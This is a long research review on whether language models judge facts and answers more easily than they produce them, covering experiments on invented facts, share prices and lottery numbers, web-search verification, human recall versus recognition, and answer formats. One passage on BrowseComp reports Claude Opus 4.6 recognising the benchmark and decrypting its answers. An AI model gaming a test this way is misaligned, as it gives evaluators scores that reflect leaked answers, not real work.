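Davidson and colleagues also tested what happens when a fact changes, by training the models on rewritten sentences that gave each fact a new answer. When asked directly, the models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. A verifier in this state would therefore accept outdated answers. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was false, and the researchers point out that real updates rarely include one either. For example, an article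 about a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

The evidence for early verification may have a weakness. The appendix describes false statements that pair an invented answer with a real subject, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject these and accept the true statement merely because both names in the true statement are familiar from its recent training, without having learned that they belong together. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would be a stricter test.

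### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues' tests of commercial models avoid this weakness, because the false statements differ from the true ones only in their numbers. The researchers couldn't see the training data of the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, so they used public coverage as a rough guide to how often each model had met a fact. They chose three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024:

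- **Share prices**, with the most coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 index, which they altered by up to 2% to make false statements.
- **Basketball scores**, with less coverage: results of NBA games, altered by one to ten points.
- **Lottery numbers**, with very little coverage: winning Mega Millions draws, with two of the numbers changed.

The models passed through three stages as coverage increased. With too little coverage, they could neither state nor judge the facts. With somewhat more, they could judge facts they couldn't reliably state, and with heavy coverage they could do both. They were generally further along for recent events than for old ones, and they reached the last stage for earlier years of share prices than of basketball scores. They never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

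The averages over the three kinds of facts, with the models set to low reasoning effort, were as follows.

| Model | Correct direct answers | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |

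Every model except GPT 5.4 Nano could tell true statements from false ones to some degree. Nano accepted false statements more often than true ones. Its balanced accuracy was 39%, worse than guessing, yet subtracting its score for direct answers still gives an apparent gap of 39 points. Some of the difference between answering and judging also reflects willingness to answer rather than knowledge. GPT 5.4 Mini and Nano often declined to give lottery numbers, but no model declined to judge a statement.

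When the models couldn't recall a fact, they sometimes relied on guesses about how the prompt was written. Gemini 3.1 Pro once reasoned that a set of lottery numbers was probably right because such prompts often quote real data. Another time it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up to test it.

More reasoning didn't help much. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but also 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Its direct answers barely improved. Written reasoning can't supply a score that the model never learned, though it can help a model check a Sudoku grid.

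For facts in the middle regime, judging can be much more useful than answering. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, where Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it answers correctly about half the time. If they ask it to judge each of their scores, it accepts true scores 80% of the time and false ones 12% of the time. Assuming the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. When it accepts only one score, it is therefore right about 97% of the time.

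Partial knowledge can explain much of this advantage. Suppose a model remembers each of the six numbers in a lottery draw 80% of the time, independently of the others. It can state the whole draw only 26% of the time. But if someone changes two of the numbers, it remembers at least one of the two original numbers 96% of the time, which is enough to reject the false version. Checking requires only enough knowledge to tell the proposed answer from the true one, so a false answer closer to the truth takes more knowledge to reject.

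Davidson and colleagues also tested closer candidates by asking models whether a particular song held a particular rank on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the same problem they saw after updating the invented facts. But for Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks were about as hard to reject as songs from earlier ones. Uncertainty about dates would explain that at least as well as an outdated answer that persisted.

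### Judging a claim and filtering guesses

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had seen the trivia facts often enough to reach the last regime, where both abilities are strong. That can't be the whole explanation, since even the best models got most of the questions wrong. It would work only if each model knew almost every fact either well or not at all.

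The studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues altered true answers, while Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes. Suppose a model, when asked for a name, gives the right one a probability of 5%, one particular wrong name 40%, and each of 1,100 other names 0.05%. As a verifier, it accepts any name to which it gives more than 1%.

This model almost always accepts the right name and rejects a random wrong one when shown both. It is much worse at filtering its own guesses, because it accepts the wrong name it guesses most often along with the right one. Only 11% of the guesses it accepts are correct, compared with 5% of all its guesses.

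The two experiments therefore tested different things. Song and colleagues found that base models from 2024 or earlier, giving one-word verdicts, essentially could not improve their factual answers by filtering their own guesses. Davidson and colleagues found that, for facts with moderate coverage, a person with a specific claim learns more by having a model judge it than by asking the question outright. Their models also had instruction training and reasoned in writing, which may have contributed to this result.

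Davidson and colleagues didn't test filtering. Testing it on models that have learned to judge the invented facts but not yet to state them would connect the two results directly. If filtering still failed, the likely reason would be where the wrong answers came from.

Using a different model as the verifier may help, but the two models' errors aren't fully independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Part of the overlap probably comes from old games with little coverage, which are hard for both models.

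### Checking with search

A model that can search the web doesn't need the relevant fact in its weights to answer a question or check an answer. But search doesn't always make checking easier than answering. For example, the State of New York publishes past Mega Millions numbers, so finding the draw for a given date takes about as much work as confirming a claim about it.

Checking is easier than solving when a question's clues are easy to confirm but don't lead directly to the answer. For example, a question might ask for a 1960s novel whose author trained as a dentist and whose main character keeps bees. No obvious search finds the book, so the solver may have to look through hundreds of candidates. One page about the book and another about its author may be enough to check a proposed title.

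BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, contains 1,266 questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote them to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's system for long web searches, couldn't solve them. Chen, Faria and colleagues note in *DR Tulu 2* that an agent often makes hundreds of searches in a single attempt at a research question.

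A verifier can use the proposed answer to search more efficiently. *FineVerify* (2026) has a model check an answer one statement at a time, using the proposed answer to write each search query. If the question asks for a novel whose author trained as a dentist, for example, the model could look up the proposed author's training instead of searching for dentists who wrote fiction. The model is allowed to use the solver's explanation to decide what to search for, but not as evidence.

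Confirming every clue doesn't prove that the answer is the intended one, because another book might fit as well. The verifier in *PANINI-DR* (2026) therefore has to judge both whether the cited evidence supports the answer and whether it distinguishes the answer from plausible alternatives. *Bathys* (2026), which generates search questions for training, has an agent look for rival answers before it accepts a question. The agent can establish only that it found no rival among the candidates it examined, because uniqueness is a claim about every possible answer, like the claim that a formula has no solution.

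*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) presents a benchmark called VERITAS, in which answers are far easier to check than to find. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The agent has to search the web for items that fit a description and find the few whose hashes meet a given condition. Each hash is quick to compute, but the condition can't be used to narrow the search, so the agent has to list every item that fits the description. Strong web agents did badly as the number of possible items grew.

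Agents now find most of the answers on BrowseComp itself. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are too close to rank the models. OpenRouter ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August and measured 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range from 86.2% to 91.3%. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for a single Claude Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for several working together.

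Some of this success may come from obtaining the benchmark's answers directly rather than searching for the evidence. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) warns that benchmark answers have leaked onto the public web, where an agent can come across them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

The scores also measure how often agents find the right answer, not how well they check a proposed one. Several agents working together might score higher because they search more widely or because they choose better between candidates, and the overall score doesn't show how much each contributes.

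Most research questions don't have a single short answer. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that BrowseComp's easy verification doesn't carry over to the long reports that commercial research agents write. A report can score well for overall quality even if some of its citations can't be verified. A report with 200 factual claims may need 200 checks, and the verifier must judge whether each source is reliable. Davidson and colleagues add that language models write a growing share of the material that search returns, so a page that appears to confirm an answer may repeat another model's mistake.

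## Recognition and recall in human memory as an analogy

Psychologists distinguish between recall, which is producing something from memory, and recognition, which is judging something one is shown. Davidson and colleagues compare stating a fact to recall and judging a proposed fact to recognition. People usually recognise more than they can recall, so the comparison suggests why a model might be able to judge facts it can't state. But people sometimes recall words they fail to recognise, and the reasons for this help show how far the comparison applies to models.

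### The standard experiments

In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and take a memory test soon afterwards. There are four common kinds of test:

- **Free recall:** people write down as many of the words as they can, in any order.
- **Cued recall:** they get a hint for each word, such as the word it was paired with on the list.
- **Old/new recognition:** they see words one at a time and say whether each was on the list.
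- **Forced-choice recognition:** they see a listed word next to one or more new words and pick the listed one.

An old/new test gives the same two rates as an accept-or-reject verifier. The share of listed words that a person calls old corresponds to the verifier's true positive rate, and the share of new words that the person calls old corresponds to its false positive rate.

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, gives two common explanations for why scores are usually higher on recognition tests than on recall tests. The first is that recognition tests have fewer possible answers to choose from, and the second is that identifying a word takes less stored information than reproducing it.

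### Recall as generating and then recognising

Generate-recognise theories treat recognition as one stage of recall. To recall a list, a person thinks of candidate words, checks whether each was on the list, and reports those that pass. A system that samples many answers from a model and keeps the ones a verifier accepts works the same way. In the simplest version of the theory,

$$P(\text{recall}) = P(\text{generate}) \times P(\text{recognise})$$

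A recognition test supplies the word, so only the second factor matters, and recall can never beat recognition. Another implication, explained in *Memory as discrimination* (Poirier, 2012), is that any cue related to a word should help people recall it, even if the cue was absent during study, because it makes them more likely to think of the word.

Tulving's 1968 experiment contradicted the simple view that people can recognise any word they can recall. Sixteen students learned 48 pairs of common words, such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT. They practised until they could give the second word of every pair when shown the first, twice in a row. Each student then had unlimited time to tick the second words they had learned on a sheet of 96 words, half of which came from another list. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled and wrongly ticked fewer than one word from the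 other list.

Tulving attributed the misses to the cues, since TOOTH was a better reminder of the pair than ACHE alone. He argued that recall can't exceed recognition when both tests give the same cues, so students shown the whole pair should have recognised at least as many words as they recalled.

In 1973 Tulving and Donald Thomson found a much larger effect. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe their design:

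1. People studied capitalised words, each paired with a weakly related hint, such as whisky-WATER.
2. They saw a new word strongly related to the target, such as lake, and wrote down six words it brought to mind. These often included "water".
3. They circled any of their own words that they recognised from the study list.
4. They saw the original hints, such as whisky, and recalled the capitalised words.

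People recognised only 24% of the listed words they wrote down in the second stage, but recalled 63% of all the listed words in the last stage. The first percentage leaves out words that people never wrote down, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with a theory in which every recalled word has passed a recognition check.

According to Tulving and Thomson's explanation, called encoding specificity, a cue works only if its information became part of the memory when the person studied the word. Someone who studied WATER as a drink may not connect it with the water in a lake.

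Hannon and Craik tested a version of this explanation. People studied a word such as WOMAN with a similar word (milkmaid) or a contrasting one (groom), and later generated it from a similar cue (female) or a contrasting one (man). In the first experiment, people recognised 46% of the words they generated when the study word and the cue were both similar, and 53% when both were contrasting. Recognition fell to 32%, as predicted, when they studied a contrasting pair and generated the word from a similar cue. But it stayed at 46% when they studied a similar pair and generated the word from a contrasting cue, so a change of meaning can't be the only cause.

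The same failure occurs with general knowledge. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, tested 54 people without giving them a list to study. They first marked which surnames belonged to famous people, then recalled famous surnames from cues. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled.

Defenders of generate-recognise theories replied that a word with several meanings has several entries in memory, and that recognition and recall tests may lead to different entries. "Cooper" might bring to mind a neighbour, while "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore" leads to the novelist. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, tested this reply by comparing common surnames with names such as Kierkegaard, which most people associate with only one person. The 24 students recognised 46% of the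 common famous names and 47% of the unique ones. But of the names they could recall, they had failed to recognise 35% of the common ones and only 1.4% of the unique ones.

This result supports the revised theory, although an earlier experiment by Tulving and Olga Watkins found the usual failures for words with a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus". Muter objected that people know of more than one kind of cactus, so the word could still have several entries in memory.

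### Common and rare words

People generally recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. One explanation is that common words come to mind more easily, which helps recall, but people see them so often that seeing one again on a list stands out less.

Muter describes a 1974 experiment by Lynne Reder, John Anderson and Robert Bjork in which recall beat recognition for common words, while recognition beat recall for rare ones. They took this as support for the idea that common words have more entries in memory. Tulving and Sandor Wiseman analysed the results differently. Across 40 conditions from 12 experiments, they found that if *r* is the share of all tested words that people recognise, then the share of *recalled* words that they recognise is roughly

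$$r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r(1-r)$$

If people recognise half of all the words, for example, they recognise about 63% of those they can recall. The common and rare words in the 1974 experiment both fit this curve. People are therefore only somewhat more likely to recognise a word if they can recall it, whereas the simple generate-recognise theory predicts that they will recognise every word they can recall.

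A later version of the theory assumes that people check only some of the words they generate. If checking can only remove words, a recall test should yield no more words from the list than a test where people generate words without checking, and no fewer than one where they check everything. Guynn and McDaniel (1999), in *Generate-Sometimes Recognize, Sometimes Not*, found exceptions to both predictions. People produced more of the rare words when recalling than when generating without checking, and more of the common words when they had to check everything than when recalling. This may be because people search their memory differently when they know they will have to check the results.

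The simple theory fits a sample-and-filter system better than it fits people, because an outside verifier receives each answer only after the solver has finished it. The verifier can discard a correct answer, but it can't change which answers the solver produces.

### Familiarity and recollection

Dual-process theories explain the usual advantage of recognition over recall by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Familiarity is a feeling of having met something recently, while recollection brings back details of the occasion. In the standard account, described in *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021), either process can support recognition, but recall needs recollection because familiarity can't produce a word.

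Psychologists have tried several ways to separate the two processes. Gardiner (1988) used a technique of Tulving's in which people mark the words they consciously remember studying. Smith, Glenberg and Bjork found that changing the surroundings affected free recall but had no overall effect on recognition, which suggests that recall depends more on details of the occasion.

Ozubko and colleagues' own results complicate the standard account. In their first experiment, 61 students each studied 24 words. On each of 48 trials, they then typed a word, from the list if possible, and immediately said whether it was old or new. Students who received strongly related cues judged 22% of the listed words they typed to be new, compared with 7% for students without cues. In a second experiment, students produced about as many listed words even though they didn't have to judge them. Ordinary recall scores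 therefore probably include words that people would not recognise.

The cues help explain why, because before the experiment other people had responded to them with the target word 58% of the time on average, without studying any list. A student could therefore type the right word by association alone. In later experiments, recordings of brain activity also showed signs of recollection for recalled words that people also recognised, but not for those they failed to recognise. Language models can likewise produce a correct answer by association, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model has stored the fact.

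### What carries over to language models

A proposed answer gives a model part of the information it would otherwise have to retrieve, so partial knowledge can be enough to reject a wrong answer. Both of Tulving's usual explanations for the recognition advantage apply to a model checking an answer.

His argument about cues also applies to models and suggests that they should rarely show the human failure. A prompt such as "Did James Fenimore Cooper write *The Last of the Mohicans*?" contains both the question and the answer, which is like showing a student TOOTH-ACHE. Asking only whether Cooper is famous would be closer to Muter's test. Researchers could look for the failure by taking facts that a model states correctly and counting how often it rejects them under each kind of prompt.

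Averages don't show whether GPT 5.4 rejects true scores that it can state. For basketball games from around 2013, it stated half of the scores correctly and accepted 80% of the true ones. It could have accepted every score it could state, or rejected as many as 40% of them. If it followed the human curve, it would reject 12% of them.

The analogy also predicts that models need less exposure to judge a fact than to state it, and that they keep the ability to judge for longer. Davidson and colleagues confirmed both predictions with their invented facts. However, they also give an explanation unrelated to human memory, that a verdict takes fewer correct words than an answer. Since both explanations predict the same order of learning, the experiment doesn't show that models have anything like familiarity and recollection.

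If the analogy holds, wrong answers should also be harder to reject when they resemble the right one. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that a person taking a test can choose correctly either by recognising the target or by eliminating the alternatives, so the score depends on the alternatives. Davidson and colleagues found a similar dependence when they asked models about the Billboard Hot 100. Models were worst at rejecting a song that had held the rank in question one week earlier or later, and the effect faded as the gap approached five weeks. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones.

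James Nairne's criticism of encoding specificity, which Goh describes, may help explain these mistakes. Nairne argues that a close match between a cue and a memory isn't enough, because the cue must also distinguish that memory from others. A song and its rank may match what a model has stored about several neighbouring weeks, which makes them poor evidence about any one week.

### Being on a list and being true

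In most human recognition tests, people judge whether a word was on a list. Someone who fails to recognise WATER as a word from the list still knows what water is. A model checking a fact must judge whether a claim is true, and having seen the claim before doesn't establish that it is.

The models that accepted both the old and the new answers after Davidson and colleagues changed the facts would have been correct on an old/new recognition test, because both answers had appeared in the training text. They were wrong only because the question was which answer was true now.

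Muter's surname tests don't use a study list, but fame isn't the same as familiarity either. In the 1984 experiment, students wrongly marked as famous 14.9% of the common surnames that had no famous bearer, compared with 5.4% of the rare ones. They may have mistaken familiar surnames for famous ones. A model could similarly mistake a false claim it has often encountered for a true one.

The word-frequency effect, in which people recognise rare words more easily than common ones, doesn't carry over to judging facts. Davidson and colleagues found that models judge well-known facts better than obscure ones. Asking a model whether a particular sentence appeared in its training text would be closer to the human test, and rare wording might then be easier to recognise.

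Knowing a fact also requires knowing how the things in it are connected, not just knowing each one separately. *Human Memory Paradigms* distinguishes tests of memory for single items from tests for pairs. If a model relies on familiarity, it should tend to accept false statements that combine two familiar names. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would test this. The Billboard results suggest that models can sometimes do better, because rejecting random songs more often than songs from nearby weeks requires some knowledge of which songs went with which ranks and dates.

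Human experiments can also separate knowledge from willingness to answer. Philip Higham compared people who could leave blanks in a cued-recall test with people who had to respond to every cue. *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory* (2005) explains that this comparison lets researchers separately estimate retrieval, the ability to judge one's own answers, and the tendency to withhold them. Requiring GPT 5.4 Mini and Nano to answer the lottery questions they declined would likewise show how much of their apparent verification advantage comes from caution.

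## Answer format and the number of acceptable answers

A model that declines to state lottery numbers but agrees to judge them scores better at judging, even though it knows no more about them. Guessing can also raise the judging score without any extra knowledge. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers in a quiz and guesses blindly at the rest. If it produces each answer, it scores about 40%, because a blind guess is almost never right. If it chooses among four options, it also gets a quarter of the other questions right, for a total of 55%. If it judges one candidate at a time and half the candidates are correct, it scores 70%. The 30-point advantage of judging answers over producing them comes entirely from the format.

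The usual correction subtracts the score that blind guessing would earn and rescales the rest:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

This gives 40% for all three formats, but only because the model guesses blindly. Suppose that on each question it can't answer, it can still rule out two of the four options. It then scores 70%, or 60% after correction. The extra credit reflects partial knowledge, but it also depends on how the options were written. The same model's corrected score falls back to 40% if the writer replaces the two options it could rule out with ones it can't. If one of the options is the wrong answer the model would have given without options, the model picks it every time, and its corrected score drops to 20%.

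*Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can give historically plausible answers, reused models' poorly scored free-form answers as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models rejected their own wrong answers with accuracies between 71% and 84%. Research from 2024 had reported that models seemed to learn to generate more effectively than they learned to understand. The paper suggests that reasoning models may have changed this balance, and that historical answers may be unusually easy to criticise. The experiment also differs from ordinary filtering because a multiple-choice question always includes a correct answer, whereas a model's own samples may all be wrong.

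### Options that give away the answer

Wrong options can also be too easy to spot. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The last column shows their results after the chance correction.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected score |
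|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

After correction for chance, a model that saw only the answer options, not the questions, would appear to know a third of the answers in MMLU-Pro. In one question about entropy, the correct option is "0" with no unit, while the other nine are in J/K. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

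MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The extra options lowered the chance level by 15 points, but a model trained to find cues to the answer in the options, without seeing the questions, scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Adding wrong options therefore doesn't necessarily make a test harder. Without that training, however, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options, and a model that can read the question may not use the cues at all.

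### The same questions without options

Chandak and colleagues also removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the models' free-form answers with the correct ones. They kept only questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer. Accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored about 60%. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70% when given four options, so blind guessing can't explain the whole drop.

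The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. When given options, models usually solved the problem first and then looked for their result on the list. If it wasn't there, they tried again or examined the options one by one. A list of options can therefore help a model detect a wrong answer that it would otherwise have to catch unaided. These extra steps also made the models' responses longer than when they answered freely, so choosing an option took more computation than producing an answer.

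*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar difference for questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher on multiple-choice than on free-response, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher. Guessing would also produce a larger gap for the weaker model, since it has more questions to guess at.

Answer options don't always help, though. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), models decided how urgently patients needed care in 60 cases described in ordinary language. The larger of two Gemma models did 10 points worse in free text than with options, but the smaller one did 17 points better. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both plausible. Seeing the levels side by side seems to have led it to choose the wrong one.

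*EduArt* (2026) compares seven formats for questions about art history. Models did better at filling gaps freely than at filling them from a closed set. They did worst at selecting errors, which is a form of checking. For a model that got 80% of single-choice questions right, the reported odds imply 63% on open gaps, 51% on closed gaps and 15% on selecting errors. The formats used different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Guessing is also much less useful when several selections can be right at once. If a question allows any subset of eight phrases, a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

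### When many answers are correct

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of choosing, judging and producing answers by asking whether a perfect procedure for one task could also do another. A perfect judge could also choose, by checking each option and picking the one that passes, so choosing is no harder than judging. The reverse doesn't necessarily hold, because a procedure for choosing always picks something, even when every option is wrong.

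If a question has only one correct answer, solving it is at least as hard as checking a candidate answer, because a perfect solver can check any candidate by comparing it with its own answer. A perfect checker can find the answer only by trying candidates until one passes, which may take exponentially many attempts.

This argument fails when a question has several correct answers, because producing one of them doesn't reveal whether a different candidate is also correct. Producing an answer also gets easier. If *S* is the set of possible answers and *A* the set of correct ones, a solver that tries answers at random and checks each one needs on average

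$$\frac{|S|}{|A|} \text{ attempts}$$

Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart at a board. A larger board is easier to hit, but someone still has to say exactly where its edge is. For example, it is easy to write down two networks that differ in more than the labels of their points, since two networks with different numbers of connections will do. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs in this way can be much harder. (The paper calls this problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that, and most theorists doubt it.)

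A large number of correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard. If the task is to name an odd number, half of all whole numbers are correct, so random guessing takes two tries on average. Checking is just as easy, because it only requires looking at the last digit. Checking becomes harder than solving only when the boundary between right and wrong answers is hard to determine and the solver can choose answers far from it.

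Chandak and colleagues tested all three tasks on MMLU-Pro and on hard problems from MATH. Models of every size did much better at choosing than at judging or producing. Their scores for judging and producing were close, though smaller models were worse at judging. A model got credit for judging a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one, seeing each separately. With ten options and independent errors, a model that judges 95% of options correctly would score about 60%, so the close scores for judging and producing may not be evidence against a verification advantage.

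A model can also score similarly in two formats while succeeding on different questions. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it judged options one at a time and about 52% when it answered freely. Chandak and colleagues measured whether it succeeded on the same problems using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with free answering was only moderate, at 0.43, when the model judged options one at a time, and lower still, at 0.26, when it chose among them. In most of the disagreements between choosing and free answering, the model got the problem right with options but couldn't solve it without them.

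### Judging candidates and listing them all

Having many correct answers makes it easier to produce one of them but harder to produce all of them, which is necessary when a model writes an answer key. If a question has five correct answers and a model has an independent 80% chance of producing each, it produces at least one almost every time but all five only 33% of the time.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares this kind of listing with judging. In the main test, the researchers gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to list every word that fit or to judge the words one at a time. Another test used whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3". In both, a program determined the correct set by applying the rule, so no model had to grade the results. Each test had 240 lists, and the models answered without written reasoning.

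The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of accepted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model accepts.

| Model | Words: listing | Words: judging | Numbers: listing | Numbers: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
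| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

On average about five of the 15 words fit the rule, so a model that copied out all 15 would score about 0.49. Even the largest model's word lists scored no better than this baseline, and the smallest model's judgments scored only moderately better.

Part of the difference comes from having to write a list. The smallest model often wrote words that weren't among the 15. Replacing the free list with a form with a checkbox for every word raised the 14B model's score from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging.

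The three smaller models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when asked to write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, so misunderstanding the rule does not explain their errors in listing. Written reasoning nearly removed the gap between listing and judging for stronger models. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 at listing and 0.93 at judging without reasoning, and 0.98 at both with it. Reasoning lets a model go through the words one by one, which turns listing into a series of judgments.

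That remedy needs a rule that the model can apply and a list of candidates to apply it to, and a question about synonyms provides neither. In a test based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, the 72B model listed only 58% of the recorded synonyms for a given sense. The researchers saw a related failure in programming, where tests written by models often reject correct code.

Reviewing an answer key is a poor way to find missing entries because, like a case left out of a proof, they aren't on the page for the reviewer to question. The researchers planted errors in answer keys for the word lists and had GPT-5.1 correct them with all 15 words in view. It removed 94% of the planted wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones. But it also removed entries from 64% of the keys that had no errors, and added entries to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a 30-point advantage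 for wrong entries and a nine-point advantage for missing ones, which could be due to chance.

### Whether a short verdict is easier

A model has fewer opportunities to make a mistake when writing a verdict, which can be a single word, than when writing an answer that may run to several pages. But a short output can still require a lot of work. 3-SAT, for example, is NP-complete even though its answer is only yes or no. A short verdict is also easier to guess correctly, which makes judging look easier than it is.

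Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful version of the argument in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. They reason that writing a solution requires a model to plan a long text and keep it consistent, while judging one mainly requires detecting errors. A small model might detect errors internally even if it can't write good solutions or assessments.

Li and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then scored the solutions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. Li and colleagues tried to predict these scores using models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to score the same solutions, and they also trained simple classifiers on its internal activations. For Qwen3-1.7B, the F1 score for telling good from poor logic in MATH solutions was 51% when the model stated its judgment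 and 84% when a classifier used its activations.

This experiment compares two ways of getting a judgment from a model. It doesn't compare judging with solving, so it can't show that judging requires less capacity. If anything, it counts against the idea that short verdicts are easy, because the small models did badly at stating the score.

The classifiers also had the advantage of training on DeepSeek's scores. Training the smallest model directly on those scores helped much less, so the scores alone don't explain the result. But the scores are another model's ratings, and the classifiers may have learned features specific to one benchmark. When Li and colleagues trained classifiers for Qwen3-1.7B on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on another, F1 scores for separating good solutions from poor ones fell from 72–93% to 24–63%. A classifier that labelled every solution poor would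 score about 45%, and six of the ten transferred classifiers scored no higher than that.

Experiments by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, help explain why a model's stated verdict can be worse than its internal judgment. They used AUROC to measure how well the model's internal activations separated correct from wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using the activations reached 0.74 after the model had read a proposed answer but before being asked about it, and 0.82 just before the verdict. Much of the useful information was therefore available before the model began to reply.

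Jang and colleagues then changed what the reply meant, by asking whether the answer was *incorrect* or telling the model to say "No" for a correct answer. Across four such changes, the AUROC of the models' verdicts fell by 0.13 on average, while that of a classifier adjusted to ignore the effects of the instructions fell by only 0.02. The models still had the information needed to judge the answers, but they were worse at choosing the right word to reply with.

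### Probabilities and written assessments

Song and colleagues scored answers both by the probability of the word "Correct" and by written assessments. The table shows how many points each filter added to the accuracy of Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics. The last column shows the gain when only answers that passed all three filters were kept.

| Model | Probability of "Correct" | Written yes or no | Written mark out of ten | All three |
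|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Probabilities worked better for the smaller models, which may have had trouble writing a useful assessment. Probabilities also allow finer distinctions than marks out of ten. When models gave marks out of ten, the most common mark was ten, so many answers were tied.

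But probabilities were less reliable than written assessments across model families. For some medium-sized models, including Llama-3 8B, some filters based on probabilities didn't help or made results worse, while written assessments always helped models of that size or larger. Written assessments tended to improve accuracy slightly on most problems, whereas probabilities improved it a lot on some and reduced it on others. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated, which may be why combining them usually worked better than using either alone.

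The probability a model assigns to the word "Correct" is different from the probability it assigns to an answer's own text. Chandak and colleagues also tested the older method of choosing the option whose text is most likely to follow the question, according to the model. On the MATH problems, this method's agreement with whether the model could solve them was 0.07, barely above chance. A long calculation may lead to an answer that the model assigns a low probability before working through the problem.

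Reasoning before a verdict doesn't always make it more accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 13 small models as judges, both with verdicts of at most ten tokens and with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Eight of the 13 judged mathematics more accurately with the short verdicts, while eight did better with reasoning on commonsense and other general questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 71% to 95%.

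These models could see the correct answer, so judging mathematics often meant comparing two numbers. The prompt for short verdicts also told them to look only at the final answer. Both conditions make reasoning less useful for judging mathematics than it would be for a verifier that has to work out for itself whether a solution is right.

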